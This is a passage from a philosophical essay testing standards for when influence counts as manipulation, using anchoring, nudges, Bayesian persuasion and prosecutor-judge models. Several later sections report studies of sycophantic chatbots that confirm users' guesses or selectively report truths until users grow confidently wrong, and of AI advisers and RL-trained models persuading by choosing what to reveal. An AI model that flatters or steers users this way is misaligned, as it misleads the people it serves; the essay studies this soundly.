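Suppose a shop sells two washing machines at the same price. Each has two features, and as far as the buyer knows, each feature is equally likely to be worth $20 to her or nothing. Looking one up takes $3 worth of effort. In fact, one of machine A's features is worth $20 to her, and both of machine B's are. The salesman advertises A's valuable feature on a large sign, so she learns about it without looking it up. She now expects A's features to be worth $30 and B's to be worth $20. Looking up one more feature could at most bring the two machines level, and a longer search would on average take more effort than it was worth. So she buys A. Without the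 sign, she would have looked up one feature at random, and three of the four features would have led her to buy B.

Her reasoning needs no correction, yet the salesman got her to buy the worse machine by choosing which facts she could easily learn. Anyone who denies C because the rug buyer was resource-rational should also say that the salesman did not manipulate the machine buyer.

The example assumes that she does not wonder why the salesman put up that sign. If she did, she would be treating the sign as testimony, as Levy expects, but from someone with an interest in the sale. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out what a nudge communicates, and that people who can infer the nudger's goal may respond differently.

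In 2023 the same researchers showed that models of this kind could account for known effects of defaults, suggested alternatives and highlighting. Other researchers have since used similar tasks to compare people with language models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* describes one such task, a game that highlighted one row of hidden information. People looked at that row first 94 percent of the time when it was the most informative and 57 percent of the time when it wasn't, so they did not follow the highlight blindly. GPT-4o looked there first 83 percent of the time when another row was more informative.

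*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) reports that human participants who could accept a default at the start of a round did so equally often whether or not it was the best option. This may have been reasonable, because they had not yet uncovered any information that would help them judge it. But it means that a persuader who made a poor option the default would have succeeded as often as an honest adviser who chose the best one.

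### When people seem to ignore reasons

Grundmann objects in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* (2021) that Levy's account makes nudged people sound more thoughtful than they are. People often keep a default simply because changing it takes effort. Levy replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online journal, that testimony explains more than laziness does, since it can also account for framing effects.

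In his response, Grundmann imagines shoppers who know that a supermarket has arranged its products at random. Eye-level placement would then not signal a recommendation, but he expects that shoppers would still slightly prefer the products at eye level. He also points to organ donation. Doctors and politicians have long urged people to become donors, yet donor rates depend heavily on whether people have to opt in or opt out. If a default worked only by hinting at advice, it would be odd for it to have more influence than explicit advice.

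These are good objections to Levy, but they are weaker against someone who denies C on the grounds of resource rationality. A shopper who takes the jar at eye level because comparing jars isn't worth the trouble has no reason to think it is the best one, but she may still be making good use of her time.

Social pressure is harder to explain in either way. Levy holds that people can rationally rely on what others think, and in his exchange with Grundmann he calls agreement among one's peers an excellent reason to share their view. Grundmann cites Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which participants judged which of three lines was as long as a fourth. When the experimenter's confederates gave an obviously wrong answer, participants agreed with them 37 percent of the time. Some may have repeated the answer to avoid embarrassment, without believing it, and that would be less clearly irrational.

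In Grundmann's best case, which is invented, the members of a political party refuse to believe that their charismatic leader is a murderer, despite overwhelming evidence. The court's public relations manager releases ugly photographs of him and describes the trial in a way that makes him seem suspicious. The members come to dislike him, and so come to believe he is guilty. Levy suggests that they are relying on a kind of testimony from themselves. Grundmann answers that this is only a metaphor, because their dislike is not a reason to think he killed anyone. He seems to be right. Saving effort is not a good explanation either, since they already had the evidence.

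But a person who denies C can agree that the manager manipulated the party members, because they responded irrationally. Cases like this one limit how many influences the view excuses, but they don't refute it. Grundmann himself accepts that many nudges could work by giving reasons. He tentatively concludes that they mostly don't, and he agrees with Levy that settling the matter will take more experiments.

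Douglas suggests that such experiments should look for sensitivity to whether anyone is making a recommendation, since people cannot recognize a recommendation without it. Someone who took every receipt she found on the ground as a recommendation to visit the shop would perceive recommendations but not recognize them, even on the rare occasion when somebody had dropped the receipt for that purpose.

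The evidence he cites suggests that people often aren't. When Floor Kroese and colleagues put healthier food in a prominent place at a train station, it sold equally well whether or not they disclosed why. That could mean customers had already assumed the placement was a recommendation. But only 3 of 91 participants could correctly identify the nudge afterwards, so if they were responding to a recommendation, nearly all did so without realizing it.

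### What counts as a misfire

A tobacco company's advertisements can make it salient that some attractive people smoke, which is not a good reason to buy cigarettes. Levy would have to say that the advertisements engage a reasoning process that misfires. Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to Levy but objects that this reply needs an independent account of what a misfire is. Otherwise, Levy could dismiss any counterexample by calling it a misfire.

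Parmer compares this to a claim that some mechanism in the brain makes our judgments. If the mechanism were active in people who did not seem to be judging anything, and the theorist said it was misfiring, we would want to know how it normally works. Levy describes the processes behind nudges as fast, effortless and usually unconscious. Parmer replies that these are symptoms of the processes, not an account of what the processes are.

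This complaint matters for C as well. The rug buyer's habit of starting from the asking price also misfires when the price has nothing to do with the rug. If a misfire is irrational, the seller manipulated her after all. If it isn't, the tobacco company may not have manipulated its customers, which is hard to accept.

Resource rationality could fill the gap by treating a misfire as a bad result of a good policy, which means a misfire can be rational. This would not excuse the tobacco company so easily, though. Taking up smoking is a serious enough decision to deserve more thought than a glance at a poster, so a quick response to the advertisement is probably not resource-rational.

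Douglas worries that these defenses of nudging prove too much. He imagines a prison cafeteria whose staff want the prisoners to drink more water for their health. The staff spray the air with a hormone that makes people thirsty, the same one the body releases when dehydrated. They tell the prisoners what they are doing, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat. Some drink water they would otherwise have left.

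Responding to thirst usually serves people's ends, and the drug makes it serve these prisoners better, so by Schmidt's standard the drug makes them more rational. Levy's defense can also apply, because the staff use the drug in the belief that the prisoners have a reason to drink. If the drug works best on the most dehydrated prisoners, their response also tracks how much reason they have to drink. Yet drugging people without their consent hardly seems to treat them as rational agents. Douglas concludes that defenders of nudging must either find a relevant difference between nudges and the drug or accept that giving people the drug sometimes treats them as rational.

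The second option is easier for someone whose claim is only about manipulation. She can say that the staff wronged the prisoners without manipulating them, perhaps by violating their right to bodily integrity. Still, if a drug in the air can pass the test, passing it is weak evidence that an influence respects the target.

### Numbers that nobody recommends

Levy explains anchoring, among other effects, as implicit testimony. This works well for an ordinary asking price, such as the $450 that was evidence about the rug, but badly for a number that the target knows is random. If the number comes from a wheel of fortune or her own phone number, nobody is recommending it. Levy could say that people mistake such numbers for hints because numbers in questions usually are hints. But this would be another misfire, and a strange one in people who know where the number came from.

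The rug seller chose to say $3,000, so the figure is a kind of testimony, but it is not evidence about the rug. The best defense of her response is therefore that adjusting further was not worth the effort, but the evidence that people adjust sensibly from provided anchors is mixed.

If that defense succeeds, denying C has the awkward result that a seller can treat two buyers identically and manipulate only one. Suppose both buyers hear $3,000 and end up at $260. One stopped adjusting when more thought was no longer worth the effort, while the other could easily have done better but didn't bother. The seller said the same thing to both for the same purpose, and he raised both estimates by $60. On this view, he manipulated only the careless buyer. Someone who denies C can accept this, since she never claimed that the charge of manipulation settles how badly he behaved. But the charge then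 depends on a fact about each buyer's thinking that the seller may have no way of knowing.

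## Judging influence against what an unlimited reasoner would believe

The standard for reasoning well may be too lenient if it implies that the seller manipulated only the more careless of two buyers he treated identically. Someone who thinks so can reject B and compare both buyers with a reasoner who has unlimited time and computing power. She starts from the buyer's prior and evidence, and updates exactly by Bayes' rule to reach the unbounded posterior. For the rug with the $3,000 asking price, her estimate is $200, so the seller moved both buyers $60 away from it.

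On this view, "rationality" in A means ideal reasoning. A resource-rational bias departs from ideal reasoning, however sensible it is to have, so C can still be true.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Let p be the unbounded posterior after the persuader has acted, b what the target then believes, and b₀ what she would have believed without his influence. The level test measures how far she ends up from the posterior:

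|b − p|

An influence fails the level test if this gap is larger than some tolerance. The change test measures how much the influence widened the gap:

|b − p| − |b₀ − p|

An influence fails the change test if the result is above zero.

In the earlier anchoring example, the planted starting point raised the target's error from 8.2 to 24.6. The level test therefore gives 24.6, and the change test gives 24.6 − 8.2 = 16.4. Her loss would be only 6.5 if we compared her with someone of her own abilities who knew about the planted start. The rug buyer would have guessed $200 if the seller had said nothing, so both tests give $60.

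The change test compares a person's beliefs before and after the influence with the same posterior, which includes any evidence the persuader supplied. Suppose an ordinary seller's price of $450 should raise the buyer's estimate from $200 to $350, but she moves only to $275. Her gap from the posterior shrinks from $150 to $75, so the seller passes. If the test instead compared her earlier estimate with the posterior from before she saw the price, her gap would grow from zero to $75, and the seller would fail for giving her evidence that she underused.

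### Why a cheap error still counts

The main argument for this benchmark is that an error can do the same damage whether or not it was worth avoiding. A buyer who stops adjusting her estimate at the right moment saves some effort, but she may still overpay by $60, which is what the seller wanted. Similarly, someone who leaves her back door unlocked because burglaries are rare may be sensible, but we don't think better of the burglar because of it.

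Under this benchmark, being wrong is also different from misleading someone. If a forecaster honestly reports a 90 percent chance of rain and the day stays dry, he has not misled his listener, because her belief fitted the evidence she had.

Researchers already use a similar measure on AI models. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measuring how far sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy, moves a model away from Bayesian updating. This measurement does not require knowing the right answer. Here the model is the target of the influence. People are harder to measure, partly because nobody can observe what the same person would have believed without the influence, so researchers would have to estimate b₀ from other people.

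### Honest speakers and limited listeners

The level test is too strict, because any real listener will end up some distance from the unbounded posterior. A doctor who fairly summarizes twenty clinical trials will leave his patient with a belief that isn't quite what the trials support. The buyer who heard an honest price and moved halfway ended up $75 off, while the buyer who heard the $3,000 anchor ended up only $60 off. Any tolerance tight enough to count the anchor as manipulation would also count the honest price as manipulation.

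The change test avoids this by subtracting the error that the target would have made anyway. But an honest speaker can still fail it if his listener overreacts. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she has some illness, and her doctor mentions that one of her symptoms is twice as common among people who have it. Her odds should go from 1:4 to 1:2, which is a probability of 33 percent. If she reacts as though the symptom were eight times as common, she will reach 67 percent. Her estimate would have been 13 points too low without the doctor's remark and is now 33 points too high, so he fails the test by 20 points, however clearly he explained the evidence.

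The change test is also too lenient, since a persuader can pass it by using a bias to correct a belief. Suppose a buyer loves a rug and values it at $500, when her evidence supports only $200. Her friend knows about anchoring, so he asks whether she would pay $20 for it, and her estimate drops to $300. He used the same trick as the seller, but he passes the test because her estimate is now $100 too high instead of $300.

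Some people will accept that, because the friend was helping. Grundmann's public relations manager is harder to accept. He used ugly photographs to convince party members that their leader was a murderer. The evidence against the leader was overwhelming, so the members ended up closer to the unbounded posterior. If they became exactly as confident as the evidence warranted, the manager passes both tests. But he convinced them by making them dislike the leader's face, which is exactly the kind of influence the supporters of A wanted to object to.

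We could instead compare how far the target moved with how far an unlimited reasoner would have moved. The photographs and the question about $20 would not have moved such a reasoner at all, so the manager and the friend would both fail this test. But the buyer who heard an honest price moved $75 when she should have moved $150, a mismatch of $75. The rug seller's customer moved $60 when she should not have moved at all, a mismatch of $60, so the honest seller again comes out worse than the rug seller.

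### Which prior, and why the persuader spoke

Both tests require knowing the target's prior, and we often can't learn much about it from behavior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes a prosecutor who knows only that a judge convicts 40 percent of defendants. Suppose the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The share of defendants who are guilty could be as low as 20 percent, if half of those she convicts are guilty and nobody she acquits is. It could also be as high as 70 percent, if everyone she convicts is guilty and so are half of those she acquits.

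A persuader can also exploit a target's naive prior. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) models a receiver who misjudges how often his interests match the persuader's, as a client might with a consultant. The persuader can send the "wrong" message more often if the receiver overestimates how often their interests match, but the receiver benefits at the persuader's expense if he underestimates it. An overly trusting client may update flawlessly from his prior, and the consultant then passes both tests.

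The posterior also depends on why the persuader said what he did. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), a user tells a chatbot her hypothesis and the chatbot replies with examples that fit it. If she treats the examples as a fair sample, she grows more confident without getting closer to the truth, even if she follows Bayes' rule.

Suppose she is looking for the rule behind some sequences of three numbers. She thinks "even numbers" and "even numbers going up by two" are equally likely, and she mentions the narrower rule to the chatbot, which shows her 8-10-12. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, and one in ten even sequences goes up by two, then a sequence like this is ten times as likely under the narrower rule, and her confidence in that rule should rise from 50 to 91 percent. But if the chatbot always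 picks a sequence that fits whatever rule she mentioned, 8-10-12 is not evidence for either rule, and she should stay at 50 percent.

Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule like this one with the help of GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence, then repeated this with two more sequences from the chatbot. Of those who saw random even sequences, 29.5 percent found the rule, compared with 8.4 percent when the chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses and 5.9 percent when it had no special instructions. The chatbot with no special instructions also inflated people's confidence about as much as deliberately sycophantic ones did. But participants were not ideal reasoners, since only 14.1 percent found the rule even when the chatbot was instructed to contradict their guesses.

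So a user who reaches 91 percent either matches the unlimited reasoner exactly or is 41 points off, depending on what that reasoner believes about the chatbot. Under the definition, the reasoner starts with the user's own prior, which includes her trust in the chatbot. The chatbot then passes the test, and so would a liar whom she had good reason to believe. To make them fail, we would have to tell the unlimited reasoner how the persuader operates. But then we would be comparing the user with someone who knows more than she does and also reasons better.

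### When nobody can calculate the posterior

Exact Bayesian reasoning is usually too much work for testers as well as targets. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned historical trials at London's Old Bailey into games in which language models played the court. They compared the models' beliefs with Bayesian posteriors, but only for trials in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. Assuming independence let them combine the evidence one piece at a time, but the assumption fails whenever two witnesses have talked to each other.

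An influence could be manipulative even if nobody could prove it, so this doesn't refute the benchmark. But a tester who approximates the posterior has to rely on a limited reasoner, such as herself or a language model, and that reasoner may share the target's bias. The benchmark works best in experiments where researchers choose the prior and the evidence.

Papers on persuasion sometimes call the problem NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Duboscq and de Gournay (2025), in *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion*, use the term for the persuader's problem of designing the best messages, not the target's problem of updating on them.

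### The prosecutor and the judge

Even if we could calculate every posterior, a persuader could still get his way while leaving everyone with the correct one. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions whether or not defendants are guilty. He and the judge both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

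The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and whom to question. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

If he doesn't investigate, she acquits everyone. If he designs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 percent. His best option is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. With 100 defendants, the results are:

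| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's probability of guilt | 50% | 0% |

When the result points to guilt, her posterior is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for a conviction, so she convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

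He can't do better than this. Under Bayes' rule, her posteriors must average to her prior, as they do here, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. She convicts only when her posterior is at least 0.5. If she convicts a share q of defendants, 0.5 × q can be at most 0.3, so q can be at most 0.6.

The judge's belief matches the unbounded posterior every time, so the prosecutor passes both tests, but he may still have manipulated her. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe their persuader as acting "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit", though they may only mean that he influences her on purpose. He made the investigation just uninformative enough to get the most convictions, so she convicts 30 innocent people. But she knows what he did, his reports are true, and she is free to ignore them.

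She is also no worse off by her own standard. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With his reports, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. It seems more accurate to say that he rigged the investigation than that he manipulated the judge. He may have wronged the innocent defendants and failed in his duty to look for the truth, but he didn't interfere with her reasoning or hide anything from her.

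This verdict relies heavily on the law that makes the prosecutor report everything, and a persuader may not need such a law to succeed. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a persuader who gathers evidence in private and discloses only what he likes, although the receiver can verify whatever he discloses. She doesn't know how many experiments he could run, so she may be unsure whether he is holding something back. Under general conditions, he can do as well as the prosecutor. Concealing evidence looks more like manipulation, but the receiver still updates correctly, so he passes the test too.

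An adviser can therefore pass both tests and still be of little or no use. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) considers an AI system that knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions. The user wants to get as many right as possible, while the AI wants her to answer "yes" as often as possible. The prosecutor's case is the same problem with one question. If the user would expect to get R₀ right on her own, she can expect to get at most (n + R₀)/2 right when the AI uses the messages that serve it best. For example, if she would expect to get six out of ten right on her own, the limit is eight. If the answers are statistically independent, she gains nothing.

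Language models can learn to persuade by choosing what to reveal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to shift opinions, and it became about as persuasive as much larger models. But it was persuading other language models, so we can't tell from the experiment how well it would have worked on people.

The washing machine salesman also chose which facts his customer would learn, but whether he passes the level test depends on what it takes to check a feature. If she could have worked out from what she already knew that machine B suited her better, an unlimited reasoner would have done so, and the salesman fails. If she would have had to look the features up, they are new evidence that the unlimited reasoner also lacks, so the salesman passes, leaving aside what his sign suggests about his motives.

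### Judges who do not follow Bayes' rule

Real judges make mistakes when they update, and the level test can then give strange results. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model a receiver who moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior:

belief = (1 − α) × prior + α × posterior

Suppose α is 0.8 for the judge, and the prosecutor knows this. To bring her belief up to 50 percent, he needs evidence that would bring an ideal reasoner to 55 percent, because 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.5. So he has to design a more informative investigation, which points to guilt for about 25 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30. The judge now judges 75 or 76 of every 100 defendants correctly, whereas an ideal judge would have judged 70 correctly.

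Yet her beliefs are always slightly off. They are 5 points too low when the result points to guilt and 6 points too high when it points to innocence. If the tolerance is less than 5 points, the prosecutor fails the level test with the judge he helps, even though he passes it with the judge he doesn't help. Bervoets, Faure and Renou note that earlier work had found that receivers who depart from Bayes' rule can get more information from persuaders.

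Everyone passes the change test with a judge like this, even a persuader who uses his knowledge of her bias against her. Each message takes her part of the way to the correct posterior, so the gap can't grow. In one example from Pan and colleagues, a receiver moves a third of the way. A persuader who mistakes her for an ideal reasoner gives her fairly strong evidence, and her average payoff is 0.30. One who knows about her bias works out that weaker evidence will get the same action from her more often, and her payoff falls to 0.25. If her bias is stronger and she moves only a fifth of the way, a persuader who knows about it gives her better evidence than one who doesn't, and her payoff rises from 0 to 0.33.

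Pan and colleagues also prove that persuasion never leaves this kind of receiver worse off, on average, than having no information, because her beliefs still average out to her prior even though each one is distorted. This is not true of every bias. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2022) cover a large class of updating mistakes and examine when persuasion harms the receiver.

The benchmark does better with a judge who neglects base rates, giving her prior too little weight whenever she updates. As Kobayashi (2026) explains in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, the prosecutor can start by presenting uninformative evidence. Her belief should stay at 30 percent, but it moves towards 50 percent. If she effectively takes the square root of her prior odds, it reaches about 40 percent, and he then needs less real evidence to get a conviction. He fails both tests by about 10 points,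 and he should, because all he did was give her an occasion to make her usual mistake.

He would gain nothing by spreading evidence out like this before an ideal judge, because the order and timing of evidence don't affect a Bayesian posterior. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) gives examples in which persuaders also gain by presenting information in stages to receivers who underreact.

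### Chatbots that mislead ideal reasoners

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user who has none of these biases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why some people become certain of outlandish things after long conversations with chatbots. It simulates an ideal Bayesian who starts out undecided between a truth and a falsehood.

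In each round, the user voices an opinion, which is more likely to be the one she currently favors. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence and reports on one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot gives the report that best supports what she just said, even if it must invent one. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood.

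When she assumed that the chatbot was impartial, and it was, she almost never went wrong. When it was always sycophantic, she went wrong in half of the conversations. Restricting it to true reports helped, but it could still mislead her by choosing which truths to mention. Even if this restricted chatbot was sycophantic only 10 percent of the time, she went wrong significantly more often than with an impartial one.

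The researchers then gave the user a correct understanding of how sycophantic chatbots behave, so she only had to work out how sycophantic hers was. She went wrong much less often, but if her chatbot was sycophantic between 10 and 50 percent of the time, she still went wrong more often than with an impartial one. Above 50 percent, she noticed the flattery and discounted it. Chatbots that made only true reports misled her more than those that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

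Chandra and colleagues compare this to the prosecutor's success with a judge who knows his strategy. But it can't happen often to an ideal reasoner who is right about how chatbots vary. When she becomes 99 percent sure of something, she must be right at least 99 percent of the time. So if she starts undecided about a claim, she can become that sure of it in at most about 1 percent of the conversations where it is false, averaged over the chatbots she might be talking to. The much higher rates come from users who don't know what they are dealing with. The researchers reply that even small rates matter, since 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

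When a well-informed user ends up with a false belief, it is partly bad luck, but the chatbot's habit of agreeing with her made that bad luck more likely. The chatbot still passes both tests, because in every round her belief matches what an unlimited reasoner would believe on the same evidence.

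## Judging influence against the person's own best strategy

The unlimited reasoner is a poor standard, partly because she thinks better than the target, so the standard counts against honest speakers. It also lets sycophantic chatbots pass, because she knows no more than the target.

Someone who wants to keep both A and C can refine B by asking whether the target did what was best for someone with her mind and its limits. The answer depends on how much we assume she knows about the persuader.

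### Her current policy

Suppose first that she knows only what she does now. The current-policy test compares her response with the one her existing policy would give in the same circumstances.

In the earlier example, the right estimate was 100 and the target usually started at 120. Her best policy was to make four adjustments, each of which removed a fifth of the remaining gap. When a persuader plants a starting point of 160, that policy leads to an estimate of 124.6, which is the estimate she gives. She has followed the policy exactly, so he passes the test. If he had planted 1,000 and she had still made four adjustments, her estimate would have been about 469, and he would still have passed.

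Most manipulation would pass this test in the same way. A liar relies on his victim's habit of believing what people tell her, and a con artist who does small favors relies on her habit of returning them. These tricks work because the victims behave as they always do.

A persuader can fail the current-policy test only by stopping the target from carrying out her policy. Suppose he keeps interrupting her so that she loses her place and, starting from 120, makes two adjustments instead of four. Her error rises from 8.2 to 12.8, and he fails by 4.6. Gorin's dean, who had a professor brainwashed, would fail too. But the interrupter passes if we describe her policy as "four adjustments, or two when someone keeps interrupting". A friend who talks her into thinking for longer than usual also makes her depart from her policy, and we would not want to count that against him.

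When the person's current policy is also resource-rational, this test gives the same verdict as denying C, so it doesn't help anyone who thinks the rug seller manipulated his customer.

### Her informed policy

The other version relies on Lieder and Griffiths defining the best heuristic relative to i, the information a person has about her environment. A persuader who secretly plants an anchor does not change that information.

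So we can add the missing fact to i and work out the best policy again. The result is her informed policy, the one that would be resource-rational for her if she knew what this persuader was doing. Her loss is

V(informed policy) − V(current policy)

where V is the expected benefit minus the cost of thinking, and we calculate both terms for the situation that the persuader has created.

If the target knew that the persuader had picked 160 to mislead her, she would ignore it, start from 120 and make her usual four adjustments. Her total cost would then be 16.2 instead of the actual 32.6. The persuader leaves her worse off by 16.4, so he fails the test.

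This assumes that she has a starting point of her own and can go back to it. If she had nowhere else to start, her loss would be only 6.5. People may also be unable to disregard a number once they have heard it, which is a worse problem. Warnings did little in most experiments with provided anchors. If she can't ignore the number, doing so isn't among the heuristics available to her, and even her informed policy would leave her anchored. The persuader would then do better on the test because his method was so hard to resist. We can avoid this by supposing that she learns of his plan before he speaks. The rug buyer could then have worked out her own $200 first, or walked past the stall.

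The informed-policy test judges honest speakers better than a comparison with an unlimited reasoner does. When an ordinary seller asked $450, the customer moved only halfway to the right estimate. If that was the best use of her effort, knowing how he set the price would give her no reason to act differently, so he passes. The seller who asked $3,000 fails by $60. A doctor who fairly summarizes twenty trials passes for the same reason as the ordinary seller, however little his patient takes in.

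The chatbot that always gave examples to fit the user's guess also counts as manipulative under this test, because she would not have grown more confident if she had known how it chose them.

The informed target should learn how the persuader picked his words or numbers, but nothing more about the subject. If we also told her that the right estimate was 100, every honest adviser who had left her with an estimate of 108 would fail the test.

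Her informed policy can also differ from what she would do if told about the trick. Lieder and Griffiths expect that even a resource-rational mind needs heuristics for choosing its heuristics, so a person who has just learned of a trick may overreact or carry on as before. An experimenter who warns people and watches what they do gets only a rough idea of their informed policy.

We can also choose whether to measure the person's loss or how differently she would have responded if she had known the reason for the influence. The friend who asked a buyer whether she would pay $20 brought her estimate down from $500 to $300, when her evidence supported $200. If she had known why he asked and ignored the number, she would have stayed at $500 and been worse off. He passes if we measure loss, even though her estimate was $200 lower than it would have been if she had known. Measuring loss suits someone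 who objects to manipulation because of the harm it does, while someone who objects to it even when it helps will look at the difference in response.

### Why rational people stay exploitable

It may seem that a sensible person would not need this extra information, because she would check where a number came from before using it. But checking takes effort too. Suppose that a check costs her 1, always reveals whether a number is planted, and saves her 16.4 when it is. If f is the share of numbers that persuaders have planted, she should check only when

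16.4 × f > 1

which means when f is more than about 6 percent.

| Share of planted numbers | Average total cost without checking | Average total cost with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| 5% | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| 10% | 17.8 | 17.2 |
| 20% | 19.5 | 17.2 |

Below the threshold, she will sometimes fall for a planted number even though she was right not to check. Checking still becomes worthwhile at a lower percentage than thinking harder does, since a fifth adjustment was justified only at about 11 percent.

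A persuader can stay under the threshold by planting a less extreme number. If he plants 130 instead of 160, she loses only 4.1, and checking isn't worthwhile until 24 percent of numbers are planted. In general, the threshold is the cost of a check divided by the loss it prevents when a number is planted. So when checking isn't worthwhile, she loses at most 1 per estimate on average, the cost of a check. That loss is small for her, but the gains add up for a persuader who deals with millions of people.

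Greater vigilance would not end this. If everyone checked, persuaders would gain nothing by planting numbers and would stop, and checking would then be wasted effort. Suppose a persuader gains 10 from a target who doesn't check and loses 30 from one who catches him. Planting is then worthwhile as long as fewer than a quarter of targets check. Behavior can settle at a point where about 6 percent of numbers are planted and a quarter of people check. Three-quarters of the people who meet a planted number are then fooled without having made a mistake.

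Some targets also lack the ability to understand their persuader. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, model agents who differ in how many layers of "he thinks that I think" they can handle. In one of their games, a sender repeatedly proposes how to split some money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. A shallow receiver assumes the sender merely reacts to events, and infers what he is like from his offers. A deeper sender can predict what she will conclude from each offer and choose his offers accordingly. She can't work out his intentions by thinking longer, because her model doesn't include the possibility that he chooses offers to influence her conclusions.

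She can still notice that his behavior is not what she expected. Alon and colleagues give the shallow agent an alarm that goes off when his behavior differs too much from her predictions. She then stops relying on her beliefs about him and acts defensively, for instance by quitting the game at some loss to herself. In their simulations, the threat of this response reduced exploitation and led to fairer splits. But they point out that if the alarm is too sensitive, people will see deception everywhere. A deeper agent can also take the alarm into account, although it still limits how far he can exploit her.

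*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, offers a formal precedent for judging a limited reasoner by how far others can exploit her. It treats her probabilities for mathematical statements as prices at which traders can buy and sell. She meets its criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from her over time while risking only a limited amount. This is more forgiving than the informed-policy test because it allows any finite loss, such as overpaying for one rug. But it is also harder for a person to meet, because the paper's reasoner succeeds by doing far more computation than any one of the traders, whereas a person dealing with a firm or an AI system usually has less computing power than it does.

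### Knowing the rate and knowing the case

The checking example shows that "if she knew what this persuader is doing" is ambiguous. A person can know how common planted numbers are without knowing whether this one is planted. Suppose the number in front of her is planted, and consider what she might have known:

| What she knows | What she does | Her total cost | Loss without this knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
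| 5% of all numbers are planted | Makes four adjustments from 160, as before | 32.6 | 0 |
| This persuader plants half of his numbers | Checks, then starts from 120 | 17.2 | 15.4 |
| This number is planted | Starts from 120 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

To judge whether the persuader manipulated his target, we should suppose that she knows about this case, and not just the general rate of planted numbers. We can use the general rate to judge whether she was careless. But if we suppose that she knows only that rate, the persuader passes the test, because it still isn't worth her while to check. He would fail in a market where 10 percent of numbers were planted, because she would check there. Whether he manipulated her would then depend on how honest his competitors were, and he could clear himself by working among honest people, which can't be right.

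The same distinction applies to the simulated user who understood how sycophantic chatbots behave but not how sycophantic hers was. If she had known this from the start, she could have discounted its reports correctly.

Assuming knowledge of the case does make the test strict. A poker player who knew that her opponent was bluffing would call, and a goalkeeper who recognized a feint would not dive the wrong way. Both lose something by not knowing, so the bluffer and the striker fail the test. People who separate what manipulation is from whether it is wrong can accept this result and say that players of these games have agreed to be manipulated. Others will conclude that the test counts too much as manipulation.

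### When the persuader makes thinking more expensive

A persuader may not need to hide anything if he can make resisting not worth the effort. Suppose he plants no number but rushes the target, so that an adjustment is worth making only if it removes more than 5 units of error, instead of 2. The first adjustment from 120 would remove only 4, so she no longer has reason to make it.

| | Adjustments | Error | Cost of thinking | Total |
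|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 4 | 8.2 | 8 | 16.2 |
| Rushed, with her best response | 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Rushed, but thinking as much as usual | 4 | 8.2 | 20 | 28.2 |

Even if she knows that he is rushing her, and why, her informed policy is still to go with her first guess. Her loss on the informed-policy test is therefore zero, so he passes.

The same thing happens with a needlessly complicated contract. Suppose a phone company stretches four pages of terms to forty. Reading them would take $60 worth of a customer's time and save her $50 on average by helping her avoid charges that don't suit her. So she signs without reading, and she would do so even if she knew the company had padded the contract to discourage readers, assuming its rivals had padded theirs too. Reading a four-page contract would have taken $6 worth of her time and left her $44 ahead.

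To catch these persuaders, we also need to compare how the target fares now with how she would have fared if the persuader had not made it harder for her to think. By this comparison, the rushed target loses 20.0 − 16.2 = 3.8, and the phone customer loses $44. Lieder and Griffiths treat a person's limits as fixed when they derive a heuristic, but they allow that changes such as exhaustion can alter those limits enough to require a new analysis. If a persuader caused the exhaustion, we need both the original analysis and the new one to see what he did.

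Rushing someone also makes planted numbers more effective. If the target expects to start from 120 and is under this much pressure, she makes no adjustments. A planted 160 would then leave her 60 away from the right answer instead of 20, so her loss from not knowing about it rises from 16.4 to 40.

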